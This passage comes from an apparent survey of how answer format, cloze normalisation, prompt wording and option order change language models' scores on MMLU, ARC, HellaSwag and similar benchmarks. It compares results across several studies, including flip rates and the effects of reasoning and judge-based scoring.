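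Eight of the 15 models scored between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge with letters, about what guessing would give, but between 31% and 50% with cloze. The gap was larger on ARC-Easy, where Falcon 7B scored 25.3% with letters and 80.6% with cloze. Model size does not fully explain the low letter scores, since StableLM 2, with only 1.6 billion parameters, scored 69.6% on ARC-Easy with letters.

The next table shows the format gap for five of the models. The last column gives the number of models, out of all 15, that did better with letters.

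| Benchmark | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Better with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −14.1 | +1.8 | +8.2 | +15.5 | +19.1 | 7 |
| ARC-Challenge | −22.5 | −1.6 | +11.1 | +22.2 | +24.7 | 6 |
| OpenBookQA | −27.4 | −3.0 | +4.6 | +21.0 | +24.4 | 6 |
| Social IQa | −26.2 | −0.9 | +2.3 | +7.6 | +13.3 | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | −53.2 | −15.0 | −5.9 | +4.0 | +7.4 | 5 |
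| ARC-Easy | −55.3 | −13.4 | −0.9 | +5.8 | +8.1 | 4 |
| PIQA | −28.5 | −14.3 | −6.2 | −4.3 | +8.5 | 1 |
| WinoGrande | −22.3 | −19.3 | −18.8 | −14.6 | −4.5 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | −51.3 | −37.5 | −21.5 | −18.0 | −0.4 | 0 |

As models get stronger, the gap shifts in favour of letters on every benchmark, but the point at which letters overtake cloze varies. On MMLU this happens early, partly because cloze scores are low. Falcon 7B gets only 42.1% with cloze, so a modest letter score is enough to beat it. On ARC-Easy, a letter score has to exceed at least 80% to beat cloze.

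Llama 3 70B scored almost as well with letters as with cloze on HellaSwag, and Gu and colleagues suggested watching whether letters would overtake cloze in more capable models. In their longer table, which gives the better of the two scores for each of 40 models, letters were already the better format for 27 models on OpenBookQA, four on HellaSwag and one on WinoGrande. The four on HellaSwag include Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are far smaller than Llama 3 70B.

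Small changes to the prompt cannot explain gaps of 20 points. Gu and colleagues reran five models on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA with different punctuation, different examples, or both. Averaging over these versions changed a model's score by at most 1.4 points. Gaps of two or three points are less certain. OpenBookQA's test set has only 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and Llama 2 7B's gap of −3.0 points on that benchmark could be due to chance.

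### Twenty-two newer models

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Eleven are base models, and the other eleven are the same models after further training, mainly to follow instructions. Unlike the other two teams, they used per-token normalisation for every benchmark. Their main results are zero-shot averages over all 22 models.

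The table adds two calculations to their figures: the gap corrected for chance, and the share of a model's margin above chance that remains in the worse format. On HellaSwag, for example, the average cloze score is 45.8 points above chance and the average letter score is 9.4 points above, so 21% of the margin remains.

| Benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Gap | Gap corrected for chance | Share remaining |
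|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 | +48.4 | 31% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 | +39.5 | 39% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 | +37.1 | 40% |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 | +35.3 | 59% |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 | +31.3 | 39% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 | −15.0 | 52% |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 | −35.6 | 37% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 | −48.5 | 21% |

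All 22 models did better with letters on the five benchmarks in the upper part of the table, while cloze was better for 21 models on HellaSwag, 20 on PIQA and 19 on WinoGrande. Lee and colleagues attribute this split to the type of task and say that cloze suits continuation tasks. They also report that every average gap differs from zero with p < 0.001. That test assumes the models are independent, but they come from three developers and form 11 closely related pairs, so it overstates how confident we can be that the result would hold for other models.

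Correcting for chance changes which benchmarks appear more sensitive to format. PIQA's raw gap is smaller than MMLU's (17.8 points versus 23.5), but its corrected gap is larger (35.6 versus 31.3) because PIQA has only two options.

WinoGrande has the smallest gap with or without the correction, partly because the models do badly on it in both formats. Their average cloze score is only 15.6 points above chance, so they could not lose more than that without doing worse than guessing, and they lose about half of it. Likewise, the gap is smaller on MMLU than on OpenBookQA only because the models know fewer of the MMLU answers. The share that remains in the cloze format is 39% on both.

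Individual models' scores also varied widely around the HellaSwag average of 34.4%. Half of the models scored below 27% with letters, close to guessing, while the instruction-trained version of Mistral Small 24B scored 86.3%. The base version scored 25.2%, yet it scored 92.8% on ARC-Challenge with letters. It was clearly able to answer by letter, so something about the HellaSwag prompt must have prevented it from doing so.

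### Adding solved examples

Lee and colleagues also ran each test with 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples, drawn at random five times. The results below are averages of the scores they list for each model.

| Benchmark | Letter, 0 → 5 examples | Cloze, 0 → 5 examples | Gap, 0 examples | Gap, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 → 78.0 | 43.9 → 47.6 | +29.6 | +30.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 → 79.3 | 41.5 → 52.9 | +36.3 | +26.5 |
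| MMLU | 63.6 → 66.2 | 40.1 → 47.8 | +23.5 | +18.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 → 89.5 | 62.6 → 79.0 | +26.5 | +10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 → 73.1 | 39.7 → 68.0 | +29.7 | +5.1 |
| PIQA | 60.3 → 78.7 | 78.0 → 78.9 | −17.8 | −0.2 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 → 63.9 | 65.6 → 68.0 | −7.5 | −4.1 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 → 64.3 | 70.8 → 71.6 | −36.4 | −7.4 |

On most benchmarks, the examples mainly help the format that was doing worse, and one example is often enough. On HellaSwag, one example raised the average letter score from 34.4% to 62.2%, and ten examples raised it only to 64.0%. The Mistral Small base model went from 25.2% to 74.6% with one example and 81.6% with five. One solved item cannot teach a model how everyday scenes continue, so most of the low zero-shot scores on HellaSwag were probably due to models not recognizing that the prompt called for a letter.

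On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the cloze score was the low one, and one example raised it from 39.7% to 61.5%. With five examples, the gap between formats almost disappears on CommonsenseQA but stays at 30 points on OpenBookQA, even though CommonsenseQA looks about as sensitive to format as OpenBookQA in the zero-shot table.

Format can change individual models' scores even when a benchmark's average gap is near zero. With five examples, PIQA's average gap is −0.2 points, but 11 of the 22 models did better with letters and 11 with cloze. The gaps run from −25.6 points for the Llama 3.2 1B base model to +8.4 for the Qwen 3 8B base model, so the choice of format affects how these models compare. On HellaSwag, also with five examples, eight models did better with letters, seven of them from the Qwen 3 family.

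Examples can also make letter scores worse. The Llama 3.2 1B base model scored 67.4% on ARC-Easy with letters and no examples, 46.0% with five examples and 37.9% with ten. With five examples, it scored higher with cloze than with letters on all eight benchmarks. Gu and colleagues also used five examples and found that this model scored higher with cloze on every benchmark.

### How the cloze score changes the gap

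The format gap also depends on how cloze answers are scored. With five examples, Codex scored 83.0% on OpenBookQA when answering with letters. Its cloze score was 43.0% with raw probabilities, 51.4% with per-token probabilities and 65.6% with PMI, so the gap was 40.0, 31.6 or 17.4 points.

Gu and colleagues' detailed results allow the same calculation on more benchmarks. These are the gaps for Llama 3 8B.

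| Benchmark | Letter score | Gap, raw | Gap, per token | Gap, per character | Gap, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 77.2 | +40.2 | +27.2 | +29.6 | +21.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.3 | +25.7 | +22.5 | +20.9 | +22.2 |
| MMLU | 66.6 | +19.1 | +15.8 | +15.5 | +17.0 |
| Social IQa | 70.2 | +15.6 | +10.1 | +7.6 | +13.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 92.4 | +6.6 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +15.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.9 | +1.9 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +4.0 |
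| PIQA | 77.3 | −2.4 | −3.8 | −4.3 | +9.8 |
| HellaSwag | 63.8 | +1.0 | −16.5 | −18.0 | −7.3 |
| WinoGrande | 61.6 | −14.6 | −14.6 | −14.6 | −14.6 |

On HellaSwag, this model scores 18 points lower with letters than with per-character cloze, but slightly higher than with raw cloze. On PIQA, scoring cloze with PMI changes a small disadvantage for letters into an advantage of almost 10 points. Which format gives the higher score on these two benchmarks therefore depends on how cloze is scored. On ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and Social IQa, the model does better with letters whichever cloze score is used, although the gap on OpenBookQA is nearly twice as large with raw cloze as with PMI.

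Robinson and colleagues compared letters with the best available cloze score, which is fairest to the cloze format but means choosing the method after seeing the results. Gu and colleagues avoided this by fixing a method for each benchmark, and their scores were at most 1.1 points lower on average than with the best method for each model. Using one method for everything, as Lee and colleagues did, is simpler but less fair on some benchmarks. Per-token scoring is close to the best on HellaSwag and PIQA, but on OpenBookQA it averages 9.9 points below PMI for Gu and colleagues' 15 models. Perhaps a third of the 30-point gap that Lee and colleagues found on OpenBookQA therefore comes from the normalisation.

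A scoring method that works well for one set of models may not suit others. Per-character scoring was best on ARC-Easy for 13 of Gu and colleagues' 15 models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a different order for a one-billion-parameter model trained only on English, which scored 71.6% with raw probabilities, 66.6% per character, 65.7% per token and 61.2% with PMI. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) scores every model with letters and with three kinds of cloze score, and includes ARC-Easy as a control.

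### How the prompt changes the gap

The three studies also worded their prompts differently. For the lettered version of HellaSwag, Robinson and colleagues asked "Which choice best continues the passage?" and Gu and colleagues wrote "Choose the best continuation:". Lee and colleagues gave no instruction. Their prompt has "Context:", the unfinished passage, the four lettered endings and then "Completion:", which could reasonably be a request to write an ending.

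In the cloze format, the prompts differ on the question-answering tasks. Robinson and colleagues and Gu and colleagues put "Answer:" between the question and the answer text, while Lee and colleagues put the answer directly after the question mark.

Two of the teams tested Mistral 7B with five examples, so comparing their results helps show how much this matters. Gu and colleagues used version 0.1 and Lee and colleagues used version 0.3, but the two versions score within a point of each other on every benchmark in Gu and colleagues' longer table. The cloze scores below are normalised per token in both studies, except Gu and colleagues' WinoGrande score, which needs no normalisation.

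| Benchmark | Letter, Gu and colleagues | Letter, Lee and colleagues | Cloze, Gu and colleagues | Cloze, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.6 | 78.6 | 58.9 | 49.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 90.8 | 89.6 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 80.6 | 79.6 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 64.0 | 63.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.4 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| PIQA | 79.0 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
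| HellaSwag | 71.5 | 43.8 | 81.0 | 79.8 |

The letter scores agree to within about a point on seven benchmarks, even though the two teams used different prompts and examples. On HellaSwag they differ by 28 points. The missing instruction is the most likely cause, although the choice of examples may also have contributed, since one team picked them by hand and the other at random. For this model, HellaSwag's format gap with per-token scoring is therefore −9.5 points in one study and −36.0 in the other.

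The cloze scores differ most on the two ARC sets, where Lee and colleagues' results are 8 to 9 points lower. Leaving out "Answer:" probably accounts for some of this. The omission widens their gap between letters and cloze on ARC and suggests that the zero-shot gaps, where no examples show the model what to do, are inflated further. Their main table compares the two formats under one pair of prompts, and an unclear prompt puts the losing format at a disadvantage, letters on HellaSwag and cloze on the question-answering tasks.

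In all three studies, moving from cloze to letters changes two things at once, because the model sees the options and also has to answer with a label. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) includes a separate hybrid format, in which the model sees unlabeled options and answers in words. The hybrid in the 2023 MMLU dispute was similar, but its options had labels. Comparing the unlabeled hybrid with cloze would show the effect of seeing the options. Gu and colleagues note that hybrid scores usually fall between cloze and letter scores, but none of the three studies measured hybrid scores across all its benchmarks.

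### Which differences between tasks hold up

Despite these differences in method, the benchmarks fall into much the same order when the prompt includes examples and the model can answer with letters. The next table shows the gaps, corrected for chance. The Codex figure for MMLU is zero-shot because the run with examples has no cloze score.

| Benchmark | Codex, many examples | Llama 3 8B, 5 examples (Gu and colleagues) | 22 models, 5 examples (Lee and colleagues) | 22 models, zero-shot (Lee and colleagues) |
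|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +26.0 | +29.6 | +35.3 | +48.4 |
| OpenBookQA | +21.1 | +28.0 | +40.5 | +39.5 |
| MMLU | +16.8 | +20.7 | +24.6 | +31.3 |
| ARC-Easy | +9.2 | +7.7 | +14.0 | +35.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | +5.8 | +5.0 | +6.4 | +37.1 |
| PIQA | −3.2 | −8.6 | −0.4 | −35.6 |
| WinoGrande | −6.8 | −29.2 | −8.2 | −15.0 |
| HellaSwag | – | −24.0 | −9.8 | −48.5 |

In the three columns with examples, letters help most on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, followed by MMLU, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, in that order. PIQA is next, with a small advantage for cloze, and WinoGrande and HellaSwag are last. The order is the same in all three columns, except that the first two benchmarks sometimes swap places, as do the last two. This agreement is good evidence that the questions affect the gap between formats, because the studies used different models, prompts and normalisations.

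Not every model follows this order. Llama 3 70B gains 17.0 corrected points from the letter format on PIQA, more than it gains on ARC-Easy or CommonsenseQA. An updated OLMo 7B from April 2024 gains more on CommonsenseQA than on OpenBookQA. Models that cannot use letters, such as Falcon 7B, score near chance on every task in the letter format, so the order for them mostly reflects how well they do in the cloze format.

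The sizes of the gaps are much less stable than their order. Regardless of direction, the gaps are largest on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge in the zero-shot results, and on OpenBookQA with five examples. The large advantage for letters on OpenBookQA remains with added examples and with every choice of cloze score. The large advantage for cloze on HellaSwag shrinks with one example, a clearer instruction or a stronger model, and it reverses for some models.

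## Experiments that reorder or relabel the options

An evaluator who uses the letter format has to choose the order of the options, their labels and the punctuation around the labels. None of these choices should matter to someone who knows the answer, but reordering the options can change a model's answers to many individual questions, even when its total score stays almost the same. Such changes are more common on hard benchmarks, mostly because models make more errors there.

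### Early experiments on order and labels

In 2023, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka showed that reordering the options could change the answers of GPT-4 and InstructGPT, two OpenAI models. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced RStd the same year, investigated the cause. A model that chooses A too often may prefer the letter itself or the first position in the list. Zheng and colleagues shuffled the options together with their labels and took the result as evidence that position had little effect.

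Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated this test and found it inconclusive, because the change in RStd varied widely from model to model. To study leaderboards, their main subject, they ranked 11 open models on MMLU, changed the test in more than 20 ways and ranked the models again. Some models moved by up to eight places.

The team saw changes that large when they replaced the letters with rare symbols, put every correct answer at B or switched to the cloze format. Putting every correct answer at B rewards any model that favours B, and the cloze format is a different kind of test, so these results are poor evidence about the effect of ordinary reordering.

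Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options in three MMLU subjects, which they had first checked for options such as "both A and B". Yi 6B's accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%, which moved it from third place to ninth. Llama 2 13B Chat rose from joint ninth to fifth, and the other nine models kept their relative order. Together the three subjects have only about 300 questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance could explain part of the movement. Yi 6B also fell to seventh or eighth place with rare symbols and with cloze scoring, while Mistral 7B never moved more than two places. The team suspected that Yi 6B had overfitted to the benchmark's usual layout, but its training data are not public.

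### Shuffled MMLU by subject

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open models on the original MMLU and on two copies with the answer options shuffled. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one, then averaged the results over the two copies. All ten models scored lower on this measure than on the original test, and the drop was largest in problem-solving subjects such as high-school mathematics. Gemma 7B Instruct lost 27% of its score on the whole benchmark and 43% on the problem-solving subjects.

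A model's score on this measure can never exceed its ordinary accuracy, and guessing alone would make it lower, so a lower score does not show that shuffling made the model worse. The correction for chance assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it does not know the answer. Under that assumption, a model with a corrected accuracy of *s* gets s + (1 − s)/16 of four-option questions right both times. The table compares this prediction with the results for four of the models.

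| Model | MMLU accuracy | Right in both orders | Predicted from guessing | Problem-solving accuracy | Right in both orders | Predicted from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 40.9 | 42.9 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 38.9 | 22.2 | 23.6 |

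On the whole benchmark, the prediction is within 4 points of the result for all ten models. Most of the difference between subjects is therefore what we would expect if models simply know fewer of the answers in mathematics. The rest may be an effect of the order of the options. Gupta and colleagues note that more than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order, such as ascending numbers, which shuffling destroys. Researchers who study school tests recommend a logical order because a random one may put weaker pupils at a disadvantage.

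### Changing many details at once

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied all these details together. It used 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, including HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, Social IQa, ARC and individual MMLU subjects. Each question had more than 6,500 versions, which combined six kinds of label, seven separators between options, six option orders, 13 wordings of the instruction, and either zero or five examples. Five models with one to eight billion parameters produced over 250 million answers.

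The most extreme result is on HellaSwag, where the accuracy of an OLMo model ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. That range probably overstates the effect of ordinary prompt changes. One of the six orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that strongly favours the first option would score close to 100% with that order and close to zero with one that puts the correct answer elsewhere. The scoring may also have added errors, because a program took whichever option was closest in meaning to the model's response as its answer.

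Changing one detail and averaging over the others gives smaller differences. The wording of the instruction changed Mistral 7B's average accuracy by 8 points. The best label style depended on the model, with Greek letters ranking first for OLMo but third for Mistral. In 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects, Mistral's score with the standard prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts.

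Adding five examples narrowed the range of scores, but scores still varied by more than 20 points on every dataset for which Habba and colleagues chart the comparison. On Social IQa, the examples made little difference. The model got some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version.

### Separators and spaces

In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, such as a comma, a new line or a # sign. MMLU scores for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models varied by as much as ±23%, and changing the character could put any of the models in first place. Larger models were no less sensitive. Models were less sensitive when the prompt stated which separator it used.

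Differences are probably much smaller between conventional layouts, since Mistral 7B got nearly the same letter scores with Gu and colleagues' prompts as with Lee and colleagues' prompts on seven of eight benchmarks.

The space after "Answer:" has a smaller but consistent effect. An evaluator can end the prompt at the colon and read the probability of " A", a single token made up of a space and a letter, or end the prompt after the space and read the probability of "A" alone. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two methods on 15 models and six datasets. Using the single token with the space included gave higher MMLU scores for all 15 models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. This changed which model ranked first, as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was 0.4 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B with the space in the prompt but 0.6 points behind with the space in the token.

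The largest gain on any dataset was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports this gain on HellaSwag, but its detailed results show a gain of that size on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the model rose from 63.3% to 75.0%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that HellaSwag is especially sensitive to spacing.

*Mind the Gap* also gives MMLU scores for one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, under several other changes to the prompt. All scores below use the joint token, except in the second row.

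| Prompt | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 |
| Space separate from the answer letter | 61.5 |
| Labels in parentheses | 64.2 |
| Numbers as labels | 62.2 |
| Extra space before each label in the list | 63.3 |
| Five random orders of the options | 62.9 to 64.0 |
| Options before the question | 48.0 |

The extra space before each label, which Gu and colleagues use, didn't help this model. Putting the options before the question had by far the largest effect, lowering the score by 16 points. Reordering the options moved the score by about a point at most, but that is a net change, so it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

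### Flip rates on MMLU and ARC-Challenge

Hanna and Feng measured changes in individual answers. They tested two closed models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two open ones, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and all 1,172 questions in the ARC-Challenge test set. They presented each question with every rotation of its options, and the models wrote the letter of their answer. The last column of the table shows the flip rate divided by the error rate.

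| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, original order | Flip rate | RStd | Flip rate ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | MMLU | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MMLU | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.3 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | ARC-Challenge | 95.8 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ARC-Challenge | 94.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 1.53 |
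| Qwen 2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 89.4 | 14.2 | 0.9 | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge | 77.2 | 30.0 | 2.3 | 1.31 |

Llama changed its answer on more than half of the MMLU questions. The total score of the same model's base version hardly moved under five random orders of the options, so most of the changes evidently cancel out in the total.

Every model had a much lower flip rate on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU, which makes ARC look more robust. But the models also made far fewer errors on ARC, and accuracy limits the flip rate. With k rotations and a mean accuracy of *a* over them, a model gives k(1 − a) wrong answers per question on average, and every question that flips needs at least one. This is Ok and colleagues' limit on the flip rate F:

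F ≤ k(1 − a).

With four options, the flip rate divided by the error rate is between 0 and 4. It is 0 if the model gives the same answer in every order, right or wrong, and reaches 4 if every error is on a question the model gets right in the other three orders.

The ratios in the table are about 1.1 to 1.5 on both benchmarks, and three of the four models have a higher ratio on ARC. Answers on ARC are therefore no more stable than answers on MMLU relative to the number of errors. ARC appears robust mostly because its questions are easy for these models.

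The ratios are approximate because Hanna and Feng report accuracy only for the original order, while the bound uses the mean over all rotations. The difference is probably small on MMLU, judging by the five random orders in *Mind the Gap*, but a small difference matters more when errors are rare. If GPT-4.1 mini's mean error rate on ARC were one point higher, its ratio would fall from 1.45 to 1.17. Claude's ratio on MMLU is also uncertain because 35 questions with no readable answer count as errors. Leaving them out raises the ratio to 1.75.

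Guessing would produce similar ratios. If a model knows some answers and guesses evenly on the rest, a guessed question flips with probability 63/64, and each guess is wrong with probability 3/4. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio of 1.31, however many answers the model knows. Real models need not be guessing at random, since a mixture of near-ties and firm errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every order, could produce the same ratio. GPT-4.1 mini's low ratio on MMLU suggests that more of its errors are firm.

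Models sometimes flip their answers even when the options stay in the same order. Hanna and Feng sent 100 questions from each benchmark to each model four times without moving the options. On MMLU, Llama's answer varied on 10 questions, Claude's on 3, Qwen's on 1 and GPT's on none. The researchers had chosen settings that should remove randomness, but companies that host models do not guarantee identical output. Option order therefore probably explains most, but not all, of Llama's flip rate.

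### Step-by-step reasoning

Hanna and Feng repeated the test with an instruction to reason briefly before answering. The table gives the MMLU results without and with reasoning. The last column shows how many of the 100 repeated questions got varying answers when the order stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd | Varied in identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 → 89.1 | 20.3 → 13.1 | 2.0 → 0.6 | 0 → 4 |
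| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 → 86.8 | 22.5 → 21.3 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 3 → 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 → 75.3 | 31.2 → 33.8 | 2.3 → 3.6 | 1 → 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 → 65.6 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 5.6 → 0.8 | 10 → 27 |

Reasoning left Llama's flip rate almost unchanged but made its accuracy depend much less on the position of the correct answer. By Ok and colleagues' formula, RStd divided by the flip rate gives the spread in accuracy across positions on the questions that flip. That spread fell from about 10 points to 1.5. An evaluator who looked only at RStd would conclude that reasoning had nearly solved the problem, even though Llama still changed its answers about as often as before.

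Only GPT-4.1 mini became clearly more stable with reasoning. Claude's flip rate on ARC-Challenge rose from 8.4% to 11.0%. The identical runs suggest that this is because written reasoning can vary between runs, which adds variation unrelated to option order. A flip rate measured with reasoning is hard to interpret without identical runs as a baseline.

Taking a majority vote over the rotations removes some of this variation but requires four requests per question. Voting raised Llama's accuracy on ARC from 77.2% to 80.6% without reasoning, and from 83.6% to 88.4% with reasoning.

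Reasoning also weakens the effect of spacing. In *Mind the Gap*, step-by-step reasoning cut the advantage of the joint token for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 2.5 points to 0.5, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both studies used models that reason only when prompted to, and Hanna and Feng capped each response at 1,024 tokens. Models trained to reason at length might behave differently.

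### Hiding the options or scoring them separately

If the model never sees an ordered list, the order cannot influence it. Hanna and Feng tested whether this makes the results better as well as more stable. In one set of experiments, the model wrote a short answer in words, with or without seeing the options. The same model or a simple program then matched this answer to an option. The program looked for identical text, then for one text contained in the other, and finally for the option with the most similar meaning.

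They also had the models score the options one at a time. The model received the question with a single option, analysed it briefly and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The option with the highest confidence counted as the model's answer. As in the cloze format, the model never compares options, but this method uses the model's stated confidence instead of the probability it assigns to the answer's wording. The table gives accuracy for the main methods.

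| Model and benchmark | Letter | Letter with reasoning | Hidden options, model matches | Hidden options, program matches | Visible options, program matches | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU | 81.8 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MMLU | 84.5 | 86.8 | 83.1 | 44.7 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.3 | 75.3 | 68.5 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 67.5 |
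| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 59.1 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 37.4 | 59.0 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ARC-Challenge | 95.8 | 96.2 | 94.6 | 53.4 | 95.9 | 93.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ARC-Challenge | 94.5 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 50.9 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 89.4 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 48.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 77.2 | 83.6 | 70.0 | 42.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 |

Accuracy fell by 22 to 44 points when the model answered without seeing the options and a program matched its answers to them. Much of that loss comes from the matching, since accuracy was 22 to 42 points higher when the model itself matched the same answers. A simple program can miss a right answer that shares few words with the correct option.

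When the model does the matching, the second step includes the ordered list again, so answers can still flip. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this method cut the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% with no significant change in accuracy. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, it raised the flip rate from 30.0% to 36.3% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

Separate scoring beats the plain letter format in three of the eight rows, but this comparison favours it because the separate-scoring prompt also asks for a step-by-step analysis. When the letter format includes reasoning too, separate scoring does worse in seven rows, by 1 to 12 points. The loss on ARC-Challenge is at most 12 points, whereas Lee and colleagues found a 36-point gap between letters and cloze on that benchmark without examples. Their models and prompts were different, but the contrast suggests that cloze scores on ARC are low mainly because the format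 measures how probable the wording is, and less because the model cannot compare the options.

Options such as "all of the above" are an exception, because they have no clear meaning on their own. On the 78 MMLU questions that contain one (6.8% of the sample), separate scoring was 12 to 23 points less accurate than the plain letter format, which lowered a model's total by at most 1.6 points. These options also distort RStd, because nearly all the correct ones are at D. GPT-4.1 mini had a higher RStd on MMLU with separate scoring (3.2) than with letters, even though its input contained no positions. Leaving out the questions where such an option is correct raised its accuracy at D from 77.4% to 82.6%.

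Ties are a more serious weakness. Llama gave its highest confidence to two or more options on 27% of the MMLU questions. Llama's accuracy could be anywhere from 47.0% to 68.3%, depending on how the evaluator breaks these ties.

### Whether rigid scoring causes the instability

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how evaluators score answers. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, four open and three closed, on six benchmarks. They put each question into 12 templates that varied the instruction wording, label style and requested reply format. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared scoring the open models by their most probable option with having another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether the written answer matched the correct one.

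The scoring method made a large difference. With probabilities, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The model wrote the right answer about 90% of the time even with templates where its probability score was no better than chance, so those low scores do not reflect a lack of knowledge. Some templates ask for a full phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the label, and the probabilities may not capture a choice that the model would state only later in its reply.

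The next table shows how closely the rankings of the four open models agreed across templates, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column gives the share of questions that Gemma 2 answered correctly in some templates and incorrectly in others, based on a check in which three students marked its answers to 50 questions per benchmark. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

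| Benchmark | Rank correlation, probabilities | Rank correlation, judge | Correctness varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |

Hua and colleagues also report correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with the judge, but those include the three closed models, which they did not score by probability. For the same four models, the improvement is large on ARC and smaller on the other two benchmarks.

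On MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, a carefully written program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so the judge isn't essential. The results also hold for older models. For Llama 2 7B Chat, released in 2023, using the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37.1% to 55.9%.

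This is good evidence that reading label probabilities from instruction-trained models can exaggerate the effect of a template. The finding does not explain the effect of order, since none of the 12 templates reorders the options. Hanna and Feng avoided the scoring problem by reading the letter each model wrote. Qwen gave a readable answer to every MMLU question in the original order, and Llama to all but one, yet Qwen's flip rate was 31% and Llama's was 55%.

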